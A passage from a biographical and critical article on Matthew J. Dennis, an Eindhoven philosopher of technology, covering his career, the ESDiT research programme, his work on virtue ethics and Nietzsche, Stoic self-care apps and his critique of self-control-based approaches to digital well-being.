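# Matthew J. Dennis: career and work of a philosopher of technology at Eindhoven

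## Education, academic posts and role in the ESDiT programme

Matthew J. Dennis is an assistant professor in the ethics of technology at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Philosophers in this field study how people should design, use and govern technologies, and how technologies change what people value. Most of Dennis's recent work concerns how people can live well with digital technology. He is also a senior researcher in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year research programme of seven Dutch academic institutions. Socially disruptive technologies change everyday life and institutions, and unsettle the concepts and values that people would normally use to judge them.

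### Training and posts

Dennis received his doctorate in 2019 from a joint programme of Monash University in Australia and the University of Warwick in England. His thesis and the monograph that followed in 2020 dealt with passionate attachments, the deep commitments to a person, pursuit or cause that shape how someone lives. According to his Eindhoven University of Technology staff profile, *Matthew Dennis*, he held an early-career fellowship at Warwick in 2019 and a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, which the European Union awards to researchers who already have a doctorate, at Delft University of Technology from 2019 to 2021. An older text, also titled *Matthew Dennis*, from 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, dates the Warwick post to 2018–19.

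At Delft he began to work on digital well-being, roughly the question of how digital technologies affect whether a person's life goes well. In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2020), an interview for a European Parliament service that brings scientists and journalists together, he said that he was studying self-care apps, phone apps that claim to improve their users' health, mood or character. That autumn he also submitted a research idea to a charitable foundation's call for proposals on human flourishing. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Digital Well-Being*, he wanted to combine approaches that other ethicists had pursued separately: building values into the design of products, cultivating good character in their users, and drawing on several disciplines. He proposed to track people's digital well-being in real time with online tools, and he thought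 the topic had to move beyond the usual books and journal articles. This was a considerable change of method from his thesis on ancient and modern ideas of self-cultivation, and it anticipates the work with engineers and designers he later took on at Eindhoven.

He came to Eindhoven as a postdoctoral researcher. The older 4TU.Ethics text describes him as an ESDiT research fellow there, so he probably joined the university through the programme. In 2021 Eindhoven gave him its award for the best article by a postdoctoral researcher. The staff profile does not date his appointment as assistant professor, but he held the post by April 2023, when 4TU.Ethics published its *Interview with Matthew Dennis* (2023).

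Alongside these posts he has been a visitor at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2020), the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Studies (2022), the Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics in Rotterdam (2023) and the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2023). Three of the four specialise in artificial intelligence or data, and his stated interests have also shifted towards AI. His 2020 biography named digital well-being as his speciality, while his Eindhoven profile now names the ethics of artificial intelligence, algorithmic fairness and the future of work. The latest dated record of his position, an author note on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *The Future of Digital Well-Being*, lists him as an assistant professor at Eindhoven. He edited the volume, which was due in September 2026, with the philosopher Peter Königs.

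### What ESDiT is for

The programme rests on the claim that technology can disrupt concepts as well as society. Van de Poel, Frank and colleagues (2023) explain this in ESDiT's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, with two examples from medical history. The contraceptive pill, introduced in the 1960s, let women delay pregnancy or choose not to have children. Together with other social changes, it altered family size, raised the age of marriage and helped many more women to study law and medicine. The mechanical ventilator disrupted the concept of death, because it produced patients who had a heartbeat but no brain activity and no response to their surroundings. Doctors needed to know whether these patients were dead, partly because of organ transplants, and a medical committee proposed a new concept, brain death.

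ESDiT's founders expect current technologies to cause many more cases of the second kind. Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and geo-engineering challenge the concepts of autonomy, responsibility, democracy and naturalness. According to TU Delft's project description, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, ethicists must therefore rethink these concepts before they can rely on them. Philip Brey, the University of Twente philosopher who leads the programme, likewise described the task as first updating the concepts and values, then using them to study technology.

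The ventilator case supports the general claim better than it supports that order. Van de Poel and colleagues themselves report that the committee compared several ways of describing the patients and weighed the ethical consequences of each, so it was already making moral judgments when it chose the concept. If that is typical, ethicists will have to revise their concepts and assess the technologies together, without treating either as settled. The book's editors also call for an intercultural outlook, because Western scholars may see disruption only where a technology upsets Western ideas. Dennis contributed to the chapter on social media and democracy, which the political philosopher Elena Ziliotti led.

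Besides studying concepts, the founders wanted methods that work across many technologies, since they considered their field fragmented. They also wanted a new kind of collaboration between philosophers and engineers.

According to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science granted ESDiT €17.9 million in 2019 through Gravitation, a scheme that supports ten-year research programmes. Six projects shared €113.5 million in that round, and ESDiT was the first philosophy project the scheme had funded. Brey was the main applicant. His co-applicants were Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven. The other three of the seven participating institutions are the universities of Wageningen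 and Leiden and the University Medical Center Utrecht.

The participating institutions also contribute funds. A 2024 vacancy notice, AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, reported more than 100 researchers and a combined budget of €27 million, which implies about €9 million on top of the grant. The notice and the Delft description both date the programme from January 2020 to December 2029. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)* gives start and end dates a year earlier, which are hard to reconcile with a grant awarded during 2019.

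ESDiT began with four research lines: one each on human beings, nature and society, and a fourth to combine the results. By November 2025 there were nine, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Digital Lifestyles* (2025). Six cover particular subjects: art; the disruption of concepts; nature and sustainability; democracy, justice and solidarity; well-being, health and emotions; and human nature, agency and autonomy. The other three, which are closer to ways of working, are new methods for ethics, intercultural philosophy, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

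### The STEM line and the Amsterdam navigation study

Dennis coordinates the STEM line with IJsselsteijn, a professor of cognition and affect in human-technology interaction. The Eindhoven profile describes the line's work as "interdisciplinary & transdisciplinary philosophy". Interdisciplinary work joins philosophers with researchers from other fields, while transdisciplinary work also includes people from outside the university, such as city officials or companies. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether Dennis still held the role at the end of 2026.

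As a small part of the line's work, Dennis invited Olivia Gambelin, the head of the consultancy Ethical Intelligence, to a panel to discuss what such a firm does. He had previously advised a bank for the consultancy. Dennis told 4TU.Ethics that he was interested in this kind of exchange because papers and books are only two of the forms philosophy has taken, and philosophers who want to deal with practical problems may need others. He also warned that companies do not always care about ethics as much as his partners had, and that anyone entering the field should be careful.

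A study for the city of Amsterdam shows in more detail what philosophers can do in such a setting. Dennis and IJsselsteijn co-wrote the resulting report, *Driving for Values* (Turèl, Geiser and colleagues, 2024), with six others. The study was done at the Responsible Sensing Lab, which the city runs with the AMS Institute, a research institute for urban problems, and it examined a navigation app that did not yet exist. Ordinary navigation apps look for the fastest route, but this one would suggest "social routes" that keep cars away from places such as schools or streets with poor air. The app would give the city a way to manage its roads, but drivers might feel that the city was making their choices for them.

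Turèl and colleagues first divided autonomy into the freedom to choose among options and the availability of meaningful options, which let people act on values they have thought about and hold as their own. They also distinguished acceptance, meaning that drivers are willing to use the app, from acceptability, meaning that the app respects moral norms. Drivers could accept a morally objectionable app or reject a morally sound one, so a user survey cannot establish acceptability by itself.

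The team then ran seven studies with about 65 participants, including Amsterdam residents, designers and researchers. It used what it learned in each round to build the next prototypes. AMS Institute's *Aligning traffic with public values is complex* describes one prototype with dials that let drivers set the weight of values such as climate, accessibility, culture and the economy. In another round, the team compared a basic version with versions built around credits, a licence with an oath, and a subscription.

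A member of the team described early findings on Justice Everywhere, a philosophy blog. When asked about autonomy, participants mostly spoke of the number of options. Some prototypes withheld the fastest route and offered only two routes that served public values. Participants would have preferred to see the fastest route as well, but they also valued options that matched what they cared about and liked seeing how a route was connected with those values. The team took this to mean that such features strengthened drivers' sense of autonomy even when the app offered less choice.

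That interpretation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study had few participants, some of them designers and researchers, and they were using mock-ups with no real appointment to miss. Most seemed unwilling, at least at first, to accept a longer journey. The AMS Institute cites more encouraging figures from another Dutch study, in which 84% of participants said they would make room early for an ambulance after an in-car notification, and 60% of those warned of a school zone said they would slow down. But these participants were only saying what they would do, and both actions are smaller sacrifices than a detour on a busy morning.

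Participants also disagreed about who should choose the values. Some distrusted the city council, and others feared that citizens would vote for their own convenience. The report tries to accommodate these views by recommending that use of the app be voluntary, with incentives for people who take the social routes, and that a democratic process determine which values the app promotes. It also recommends that the city suggest such routes only where the public benefit justifies any loss of autonomy. Voluntary use addresses the worry about coercion but makes the scheme less able to achieve its purpose. If drivers can ignore the app and most dislike detours, its effect on traffic depends on the incentives, which the team listed among the matters that still needed research.

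### Tomorrow's Value Conflicts

Dennis led a project on a related problem, how to find out what people would value in circumstances they have not yet faced. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Research project ‘Tomorrow’s value Conflicts’ awarded 50.000 Euro research grant* (2022) names the team as Dennis, Lily Frank, Minha Lee and Chao Zhang of Eindhoven, Vincent Blok and Steven Kraaijeveld of Wageningen, and Sven Nyholm of Utrecht. An alliance of these three universities and the University Medical Center Utrecht provided the €50,000 and chose three projects that year. According to *Scientist*, a biographical note from the European Science-Media Hub, Dennis was principal investigator and the project was to last two years.

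The original plan covered how present decisions about carbon emissions and scarce resources will determine many of the dilemmas that later generations face, and how technologies that enhance the human body may change what those generations regard as a good life. This raises the question of how ethicists and engineers can judge such developments before anyone has lived with the results.

By February 2023, when the team met researchers from a British-Dutch project on the Anthropocene at a two-day workshop in Oxford, the focus was on the environment and the reliability of moral intuitions. The workshop programme, Hertford College's *Future Value Conflicts in the Anthropocene* (2023), describes two obstacles. Environmental problems emerge slowly, so people often cannot picture them until it is too late to act. Most professional ethicists are white, male, Western and well paid, and this background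 appears to influence their intuitions about the future. The project turned to experimental philosophy, which brings empirical data into ethical reasoning, and to virtual reality in particular. Some experimental philosophers had suggested that people may judge a moral dilemma differently when they experience it through a headset instead of reading about it.

Virtual reality might well help with the first obstacle, since it makes a remote situation vivid. It does little about the second, because only a wider choice of participants would broaden a narrow group of ethicists. The changed intuitions may also be no better than the original ones. Someone has to decide what the simulated future looks like, who suffers in it and how badly, and the project started from the premise that initial assumptions easily sway people's judgments about the future. To show that virtual reality improves intuitions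 and doesn't just change them, researchers would need some independent evidence that the new judgments are better.

The workshop did not produce such a test. Its discussions drew on philosophical work about prudence and well-being over time, including Eleonora Viganò's treatment of advance healthcare directives in dementia, where people decide for a later self who may no longer share their values. Lee presented the empirical results, which concerned present-day conflicts. In one set of studies, people reacted to a virtual agent that raised disputes at work. They liked the agent for conflict training, but not as a mediator between people of different cultures. Non-Western participants thought an agent could help someone save face, whereas Western participants preferred to settle matters in person and rated the agent as less competent. A separate analysis of interviews found that people speak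 quietly and evenly when they describe their own moral conflicts. The virtual agent studies support the project's concern about cultural background, but neither they nor the interviews address whether immersion improves judgments about the distant future.

Dennis's publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, runs to 2026 but includes no item labelled as a result of the project, so the project's main question remains open.

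### Virtual reality in education

Dennis returned to the idea on 27 September 2023, when he spoke at a European Parliament workshop on technology in education. The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which advises its members on scientific matters, organised the event. In an interview beforehand, European Science-Media Hub's *Virtual and augmented reality in education*, he described a spectrum of immersive technologies from virtual reality, which surrounds a headset wearer with a simulated world, to augmented reality, which lays digital information over the real one. He expected augmented reality, the simpler of the two, to be more valuable in schools, although he also predicted that within 10 to 15 years virtual experiences would be hard to tell from real ones at first sight.

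Some of the benefits he named are practical, such as letting a class visit a particle accelerator or a simulated solar system without the expense and pollution of travel. He was more interested in moral education. Philosophers have long regarded the ability to see the world through another person's eyes as central to empathy and compassion, and he claimed that a headset can provide something close to it. The other person might belong to a group that faces discrimination today or might not yet be born. As an example of the latter, he mentioned public-engagement work by the Dutch organisation Next Nature Network. He cited no measured effect on anyone's moral judgment, so the claim was about as well supported as it had been in Oxford seven months earlier.

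His objections concerned the companies that would sell the equipment. Commercial headsets in classrooms could gather intimate data about children, which technology firms have so far been unable to obtain and could use to learn a great deal about future customers. Dennis found this argument against commercial partners compelling. It applies to lessons in empathy as much as to any others, and perhaps more, because a pupil's reactions to another person's suffering are highly intimate. Dennis also recalled that technology companies had promoted digital classrooms as a replacement for ordinary teaching during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that many of these had worked badly unless teachers built them into traditional lessons. Schools also need products that last, and a company or its product may disappear well before a school is ready to replace it.

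He concluded that European lawmakers should not leave the industry to regulate itself. The European Union's data protection law had already influenced companies far outside the EU, and he thought it could do the same with rules for immersive technology. He wanted rules on data and on depictions of violent or sexual crime, as well as standards for classroom use that would keep virtual lessons from displacing the core of education.

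### The Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of AI

Dennis also co-directs the Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, according to ERATO's *Matthew J. Dennis*, his biography as a member of an international advisory board at the University of Turin. His Eindhoven profile does not list the position. Most of the center's members, like Dennis, belong to Eindhoven's Philosophy & Ethics Group. They study the philosophical, ethical and social questions that AI raises and work with industry, policymakers and civil society, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*.

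The center held a workshop in May 2025. The programme, PhilEvents' *AI, Cognition, and Agency* (2025), included talks on neural implants and on whether self-driving cars form anything like a human driver's understanding of the road. Carlos Montemayor of San Francisco State University gave the main lecture, on how the abilities of artificial minds unfold over time differently from those of humans and animals. Charlie Kuppens of Tilburg University argued that generative AI should not count as an artist, because it contributes to a work without creative intention. Dennis has written on the closely related question of whether creativity requires intention.

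## Self-cultivation and virtue: the early philosophy

Dennis came to technology from moral philosophy, particularly virtue ethics. Many modern moral theories start with whether an act breaks a rule or has good consequences, but virtue ethics starts with what a good character is and how it contributes to a flourishing life, which the Greeks called *eudaimonia*. Virtue ethicists therefore have to explain how people acquire a good character.

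Plato and Aristotle emphasized training the young. In *Cultivating Character and the Promise of Online Technologies*, an essay for the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues in Birmingham, Dennis contrasts them with the later Stoics, Epicureans and Skeptics, who devised exercises for adults. The Roman Stoic Seneca, for example, described a philosopher who asked himself every night which failing he had cured that day and which vice he had resisted. Self-cultivation is deliberate work on one's own character through repeated practices of this kind.

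Dennis and Sander Werkhoven edited *Ethics and Self-Cultivation* (2018). According to the book's summary on PhilPeople, the revival of virtue ethics had mostly been a revival of Aristotle, combined with a modern preoccupation with which actions are right. The book still includes an essay on the Aristotelian account of habit, alongside one on the Stoics and the French philosopher Michel Foucault. The editors and Quassim Cassam wrote the epilogue, on the value of self-knowledge for people who want to change themselves.

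### Passionate attachments

A marriage, a scientific career or a political cause can shape a life more than any moral rule does. Harry Frankfurt, Bernard Williams and Susan Wolf argued this point and thought moral philosophers had paid it too little attention. Frankfurt wrote on what people care about, Williams on the "ground projects" that give them a reason to go on living, and Wolf on what makes a life meaningful. All three hold that such attachments bear on how one should live. A painter may have good reason to keep painting even if it makes her neither richer nor morally better.

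They were less hopeful that philosophy could help people shape their attachments. In the thesis *Cultivating Our Passionate Attachments*, Dennis (2019) reads each of them as arguing either that people cannot actively cultivate their attachments or that no philosophical theory can explain how to do it. That leaves the matter to personal preference, self-help manuals, religious guidance or, in extreme cases, clinical psychology. Dennis found this too pessimistic and looked to the Hellenistic schools for a method. His supervisors, Michael Ure and Keith Ansell-Pearson, had both written on Nietzsche's debt to those schools.

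Dennis approached them through two French interpreters, Pierre Hadot and Michel Foucault. Hadot argued that ancient philosophy consisted largely of spiritual exercises, from dialogue to meditation and contemplation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Hadot (1922-2010)*, he thought their main aim was to form the student, not merely to inform. Foucault wrote of "technologies of the self", the practices by which people shape themselves. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Foucault was not entitled to this idea, because his earlier work treated knowledge and argument as tools of power. Dennis replies that Foucault's earlier and later work are compatible, because people shaped by power can still use practices of their own to resist it.

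The book that followed, *Cultivating Our Passionate Attachments* (2020), distinguishes the cultivation of attachments from moral and prudential self-cultivation. Learning to be more truthful is moral self-cultivation because it develops one's character, while learning to save money is prudential because it serves one's interests.

In *Technologies of Self-Cultivation for Contemporary Life*, a conference draft, Dennis (2020) follows Foucault in holding that the Stoic exercise of imagining misfortunes in advance serves mainly to judge the worth of what one is doing now, and only secondarily to prepare for disaster. Suppose a violinist has loved music since childhood, but years of auditions have turned that love into a need to win. Once a week, she imagines an injury that ends her career. She may find that she would hardly miss the competitions but would grieve for the quartets she plays with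 friends. She can then plan her weeks around the quartets and check each night whether she kept to the plan. After a year, she may love music as much as before but value different things in it.

A strict Stoic might use the same exercise to care less about music, since the Stoics aimed at *apatheia*, or freedom from the passions. Dennis answers that Hellenistic self-cultivation was never only about removing passions, and he deliberately takes the exercises beyond their historical use. That is legitimate, but it means their long history can't show that they deepen attachments. The evidence would have to come from people who try them for this purpose.

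Another worry is that attachments lose their value when people manage them. Frankfurt thought that people cannot simply choose what they love, and we value a friend's loyalty partly because he did not adopt it to improve his own life. *Philosophy of Devotion*, a study of commitments that resist critical reflection, suggests a further difficulty, because some people treat a value or relationship as something they must not trade for ordinary goods or even consider trading. The violinist can safely ask what her career is worth to her, but a father who regularly asked the same about his children might already have damaged the attachment.

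In the Jubilee Centre essay, Dennis considers a related worry, that habits an app makes easy to acquire might not come with the right motives. He replies that philosophers since Aristotle have treated habit as a route to virtue, and that the ease shows how effective the technology is. This reply is not enough, because an effective method can produce the behaviour without the motive. Dennis grants that people who express gratitude for the sake of their own satisfaction fall short of Aristotle's standard.

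A better reply would distinguish cultivating an attachment from choosing one. The violinist already loved music, without having decided to, and she gave that love time and attention for the sake of the music. The objection is much stronger against someone who tries to create an attachment from nothing because a meaningful life seems to require one. The book also raises the question of what distinguishes good attachments from bad ones, which any theory of this kind must answer because the same exercises could deepen an obsession.

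### Nietzsche's virtues

In a 2019 article, Dennis read Nietzsche as a virtue ethicist, although Nietzsche called himself an immoralist. Dennis pointed out that Nietzsche wrote approvingly of ancient ethics and scornfully of Kant and the utilitarians. Ancient philosophers thought the virtues were whatever traits a person needed to reach the ideal life, and Dennis proposed that Nietzsche connected virtue to the ideal life in the same way.

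This would help explain why Nietzsche never settled on a list of virtues. In 1881 he named honesty, bravery, magnanimity and politeness, and a few years later courage, insight, sympathy and solitude. Commentators have added many more. On Dennis's reading, Nietzsche thought a trait could be a virtue in one person and a vice in another, depending on how it interacts with the rest of their make-up. For example, a painter of miniatures needs patience and attention to detail, while a watercolourist needs quickness and a light touch.

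Aristotle could accept this about painting, but Nietzsche extended it to morality. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, his prophet says that chastity is a virtue in some people and almost a vice in many. People with strong sexual drives who suppress them become envious and resentful, so chastity makes their lives worse.

These different virtues serve the ideal of "becoming what one is", a phrase Nietzsche used from his student letters of the 1860s to the subtitle of his autobiography. Dennis takes it to mean that people should make the most of what is distinctive in their nature, upbringing and circumstances. Everyone has the same general ideal, but because people differ, so do the traits that help them reach it. Dennis adds that some traits, which he calls "virtues of self-cultivation", help anyone who attempts it. They include courage, honesty with oneself and self-mastery.

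Dennis's argument is weakest on which virtues belong in this group. He rejects another scholar's proposal that proficiency is a central Nietzschean virtue, because proficiency is useful in any practical activity, including cooking. But self-mastery is also useful to a cook, so he needs to show that self-mastery has some special connection with becoming what one is, beyond its usefulness.

Mark Alfano explains differently why virtues vary. In *Nietzsche's virtues*, he argues that they are relative to a person's type and context, and that Nietzsche stressed curiosity, courage and solitude, among others, as suited to his own type. Dennis objects that Nietzsche writes about uniqueness, not types, when he discusses becoming what one is. Both scholars rely on the same line, in which Nietzsche rewords an ancient saying that equates virtue with a healthy soul so that it refers only to "your virtue"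 and "your soul". The line shows that virtues vary, but it is consistent with both explanations.

Dennis's second article, "Virtue as Empowerment", appeared in Epoché (2020) with a subtitle about Spinozism in Nietzsche's ethics. He had already proposed in a conference draft, *Varieties of Virtue in the Modern European Tradition* (2015), that for Nietzsche a trait is a virtue if it empowers the individual as a whole and a vice if it disempowers them. He cited Spinoza and Machiavelli as precedents. Nietzsche wrote that virtue was worth having only in the sense of the Renaissance word *virtù*, which in Machiavelli means something like drive or skill and has no necessary connection with moral goodness.

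On this definition, a ruthless person's cruelty might count as a virtue if it strengthened him overall. Dennis does not defend this result in the draft, because he is mainly asking what Nietzsche believed and leaves open whether Nietzsche was right. Anyone who wants to live by this account would have to address the problem.

Other scholars deny that Nietzsche belongs in this tradition. Berry (2015), in *Is Nietzsche a Virtue Theorist?*, accepts that he often uses the language of virtue and cares about human flourishing, but argues that he is not a virtue theorist. She thinks commentators can make him one only by reading selectively or dismissing inconvenient passages as irony or exaggeration. Nietzsche sometimes attacked eudaimonism, the view that ethics rests on flourishing, and Dennis cites with approval an argument that these attacks reveal an underlying commitment to it. This is uncomfortably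 close to the kind of reading Berry criticizes, since it treats a denial as a form of agreement. Nietzsche's repeated appeals to become what one is are better evidence for Dennis's reading. They show that Nietzsche had an ideal of character, though not that he understood it as the ancients understood flourishing.

### Stoic exercises on a phone

Dennis ended his book by suggesting that new technologies could bring Hellenistic exercises into the present, and by then several companies had built phone apps based on Stoic texts. Foucault had said that people could not simply revive the ancient practices but could use them to analyse and change their own time. In his article *Technologies of self-cultivation* (2020), Dennis argues that app developers could improve their products by studying the exercises Foucault described.

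The conference draft of the same year describes the apps in detail. Early ones supplied quotations from the Stoics, and later ones, such as Stoa and Stoic Mental Health Tracker, added exercises, including meditations on death and an evening review. Dennis thought the apps could help people who cannot afford a teacher, but he thought some of them presented the philosophy carelessly. One app paired Seneca's letter on groundless fears with an instruction to write down something to improve the next day. Another mixed Stoic sayings with the Bible, Lao Tzu and the Buddha.

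Dennis also proposed letting app users attach notes to the Stoic texts and search them by theme. This could reproduce the notebooks, or *hupomnemata*, in which ancient practitioners collected useful sayings and their own reflections as a guide to conduct. He also admired WeCroak, an app that is based on a Bhutanese saying and sends five reminders of death a day at random times. The reminders reach people in the middle of ordinary activities, when they can still reconsider what they are doing.

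The Stoics tried to inspect each thought or image that entered the mind, as a moneychanger inspects a coin. Dennis also suggested that an app might help with this exercise by monitoring what its users look at online, even when they are not logged in to it. But in his 2020 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, he warned that self-care apps already store highly intimate information, and compared a leak to a stranger reading one's diary. This proposal is harder to accept because constant monitoring would add to that information and leave to software the vigilance that the exercise was supposed to train.

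Dennis generally thinks better of the apps' techniques than of their aims. The Jubilee Centre essay describes six techniques: mood records, habit prompts, mindfulness, written reflection, virtual communities and game-like rewards. Some improve on older methods. For example, people's present mood distorts their memory of past moods, so an app that records moods several times a day can give a doctor better information. Others, such as the "streak" that grows with each consecutive day of use, build on ordinary motivation. However, a streak rewards people for opening the app, whether or not they become calmer or kinder.

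Dennis objects that most apps aim to promote a vague state of well-being and leave out moral character. Few people now share the Stoic belief that virtue is all a good life needs, but many philosophers think it is at least part of one. Dennis told 4TU.Ethics that the apps' ideals were "often limited, unimaginative, and sometimes downright unethical". In the European Science-Media Hub interview, he gave the example of some apps that encourage young users to conform to gender stereotypes. He thought developers could use the same techniques to help users question those stereotypes.

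The charge is convincing for the apps he describes, but he relies on selected examples, so it is unclear how much of the industry it applies to. A narrow aim is also not a fault in an app that someone downloads only to sleep better, and Dennis agrees that developers are not obliged to pursue a moral agenda. According to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *Well-being in a Digital World*, he has called for an international quality mark for apps that meet ethical standards. Such a mark could quite easily cover privacy or harmful stereotypes, but ideals of character would be harder to include, especially if the virtues differ from person to person, as he takes Nietzsche to believe.

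### Online exemplars and fame

People also find ideals of character in other people, and social media lets them watch far more lives. In *Nietzsche's Untimely Prophecy*, Dennis (2023) argues that some platforms have produced new ethical ideals, many of them about self-cultivation. He draws on Nietzsche to explain why self-directed change matters as an ideal.

Nietzsche also gives reasons to doubt online role models. Zarathustra tells his disciples to lose him and find themselves, because a copy of his life would not be their own. On Dennis's earlier reading, then, followers should learn from how an influencer works on her character rather than try to acquire the same character. This is difficult when the influencer earns money from being imitated. Philosophers of education have added that role models need to be attainable and relevant to the learner's life, and that unattainable ones can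 lead to burnout and low self-esteem. Carefully edited online lives often don't meet these conditions.

Dennis has also written about what people can learn from moral heroes, in "Exemplars and expertise: what we cannot learn from saints and heroes". Such heroes often say that they only did their duty. Some philosophers have concluded from this that morality demands far more than most people suppose, but the paper's title suggests that Dennis disagrees. A person may act admirably without being an authority on what everyone else must do.

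Celebrities raise a similar problem, because followers may believe them on subjects the celebrities know little about. In a paper prompted partly by the COVID-19 pandemic, Dennis and his co-authors call this influence over belief "epistemic power". According to PhilPeople, they argue that celebrities have a duty not to undermine trust in authoritative sources by spreading misinformation or directing attention to unreliable people. The duty is fairly modest, since celebrities need not become experts, but they must still recognise which sources are reliable, which can be hard for a non-expert early in a pandemic.

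Dennis then edited *Philosophy of Fame and Celebrity* (2025) with Catherine Robb and Alfred Archer, on a subject they thought philosophers had neglected. The volume covers the nature of celebrity, the extent of celebrities' power and the ethical problems it creates. The three also wrote one of its chapters, "Fame and flourishing".

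## Digital well-being: from individual character to shared attention

Researchers define "digital well-being" in several ways. Burr, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, use it for the impact of digital technologies on people's lives. Dennis adopts a version of this definition that covers people's well-being and their understanding of what a good life is. *Digital well-being theory and research* (2021) ties the term to subjective well-being, or how people feel about their lives. *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, a 2021 article on companies' duties, equates it with "mature and appropriate handling of digital media" and recommends that companies help users find the right balance. Philosophers who judge a life by its goals suggest a fourth definition, on which technology serves people well if it helps them achieve what they most value.

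These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose a student spends three hours every evening on short videos. She enjoys them and feels content, but she has given up the piano, which matters more to her. If digital well-being is a feeling, she has it. If it is balance, she has handled her phone badly and should use it less. If it depends on her goals, she is doing badly. The impact definition concerns what the app has done to her, but judging whether she is doing well also requires a theory of the good life.

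The choice of definition also affects who has to act. Defining digital well-being in terms of balance makes it a skill of the user, so the natural remedy is more self-control. Dennis's two 2021 articles are largely an attack on that remedy.

### Rules, character and design

In November 2020 Dennis told the European Science-Media Hub that he had "high hopes" for future self-care apps. In articles published a few months later, he placed much more of the responsibility on social media companies.

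In *Digital well-being under pandemic conditions* (2021), he examines eight guidelines from the Center for Humane Technology, an American lobbying group and prominent critic of the technology industry. The center issued them in April 2020, when lockdowns had moved much of daily life online. It told people to limit their time online, distrust free products and notice how their devices made them feel.

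One guideline is to make a time management plan at the start of each day, week or month. Dennis thinks such a plan can help a little, but that recommending it greatly underestimates persuasive technologies, the design features that companies use to steer behaviour. Snapchat's "streaks", for example, require two friends to exchange messages every day or lose the record of their friendship. Someone who has planned a day offline must then let a friend down to keep to the plan. Dennis similarly objects to the guideline on distrust that people may know a company sells their data and still need its service.

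His alternative combines rules with two other approaches, so that users no longer rely mainly on the plan. Users would cultivate character traits that help them online, and companies would redesign their platforms to promote digital well-being. He wants each approach to make up for the weaknesses of the others.

In discussing character, Dennis draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues" and on Tom Harrison's "cyber virtues" for children and young people. A person who has become more attentive has a motive of her own and does not need to consult a rule. But Dennis, whose early work was about self-cultivation, sees two problems with relying on character. First, people can be blamed for their characters just as they can for breaking rules, so the burden stays with the individual. Second, character may be too weak. In a well-known experiment, trainee clergymen on their way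 to give a talk on the Good Samaritan encountered a man pleading for help, and only 10% of those in a hurry stopped. Some philosophers concluded from such studies that surroundings predict behaviour better than character does, and Dennis expects the same to be true of surroundings that companies have built to hold people's attention.

His redesign draws on value-sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into a product from the start. Ibo van de Poel had identified two obstacles to designing for well-being. Designers cannot easily foresee how a product will affect everyone, and they have to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Dennis thinks both may be easier to overcome online, because digital well-being is a narrower subject and platforms collect so much data. The second reason is doubtful. Platforms record what people click and how long they stay, and the piano student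 would seem satisfied by those measures, which are the same ones that led companies to pursue engagement in the first place.

Redesign also raises the problem of paternalism. A platform that smoothly guided everyone towards well-being would make their choices for them, and "benign paternalism is still paternalism". If autonomy is part of well-being, such a platform would defeat its own purpose. Dennis therefore keeps a role for rules and character, which rely on people's own decisions.

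The worry is serious for designs that remove options, but much less so for designs that change defaults. Platforms already steer their users, and a company that turns autoplay off by default but lets users turn it back on takes no choice away from them.

### The "McDonald's Model"

The second article, *Towards a Theory of Digital Well-Being* (2021), came out in the year Eindhoven gave Dennis its best-article award. In it he argues that technology companies and their critics share a mistaken picture, which he calls the McDonald's Model. By his account, fast-food companies threatened with regulation in the 1990s responded with an advertising campaign. They conceded that their food could harm people who ate it regularly, but said it was safe in moderation. This made obesity and heart disease look like failures of self-control, and the companies could leave their menus unchanged.

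Dennis finds the same reasoning in the tools Google launched in 2018. One of them, AppTimer, lets people set a daily limit for an app. When they reach it, they can take one or five more minutes, or ignore the limit. The tool is based on the assumption that well-being requires moderation and that users can moderate themselves. By this reasoning, users who fail are responsible, others may blame them, and they should feel guilty, while the company that made the app so hard to put down escapes blame and does not need to be regulated.

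Dennis argues that the Center for Humane Technology's advice follows the same pattern, although the center presents itself as the industry's opponent. The American Academy of Pediatrics' family media plan also follows it, asking parents and children to set their own goals and rules. His criticism of the advice is fair, but it is less fair to the center as a whole, which also lobbies for new laws and advises designers, as he acknowledges.

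The model is harmless in some settings. A gym can reasonably let its members decide how often they exercise, and a little guilt about a missed session does no damage. But the model does not suit cigarettes, because it relies on self-control, which addiction weakens. Dennis thinks social media may be closer to cigarettes than to fast food. If so, companies are being disingenuous when they recommend self-control while paying designers to undermine it.

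Docherty (2021) similarly argues in *Digital Self-Control and the Neoliberalization of Social Media Well-Being* that popular debate and the platforms' own tools both focus on changing individual habits.

Dennis proposes instead that users and companies share responsibility for digital well-being. He wants platforms that do not depend on users regulating themselves, as a timer does. Companies would decide which values to design for and would stop treating time on the platform as the main one. He doubts they will do this voluntarily, because they earn money from advertising and data, so he thinks legislation is necessary. He does not say what the law should require. Users would still work on their characters, but without blame or guilt when they give in to manipulative design.

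He also suggests that services should stay offline when an app offers customers little. A laundry, for example, gains from an app that replaces coins, but its customers have to download it, load it with credit and stay connected. And he suggests that social media should rely more on sound, so that people can be online in the background without staring at a screen.

The laundry example is sensible, and it applies to many small services. The audio proposal is weaker, since people can also listen to podcasts compulsively, as Dennis concedes in a footnote. In making it, he also treats the screen as the problem, although his main complaint is about manipulation, and a company could manipulate people just as well through audio.

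### Evidence on screen use

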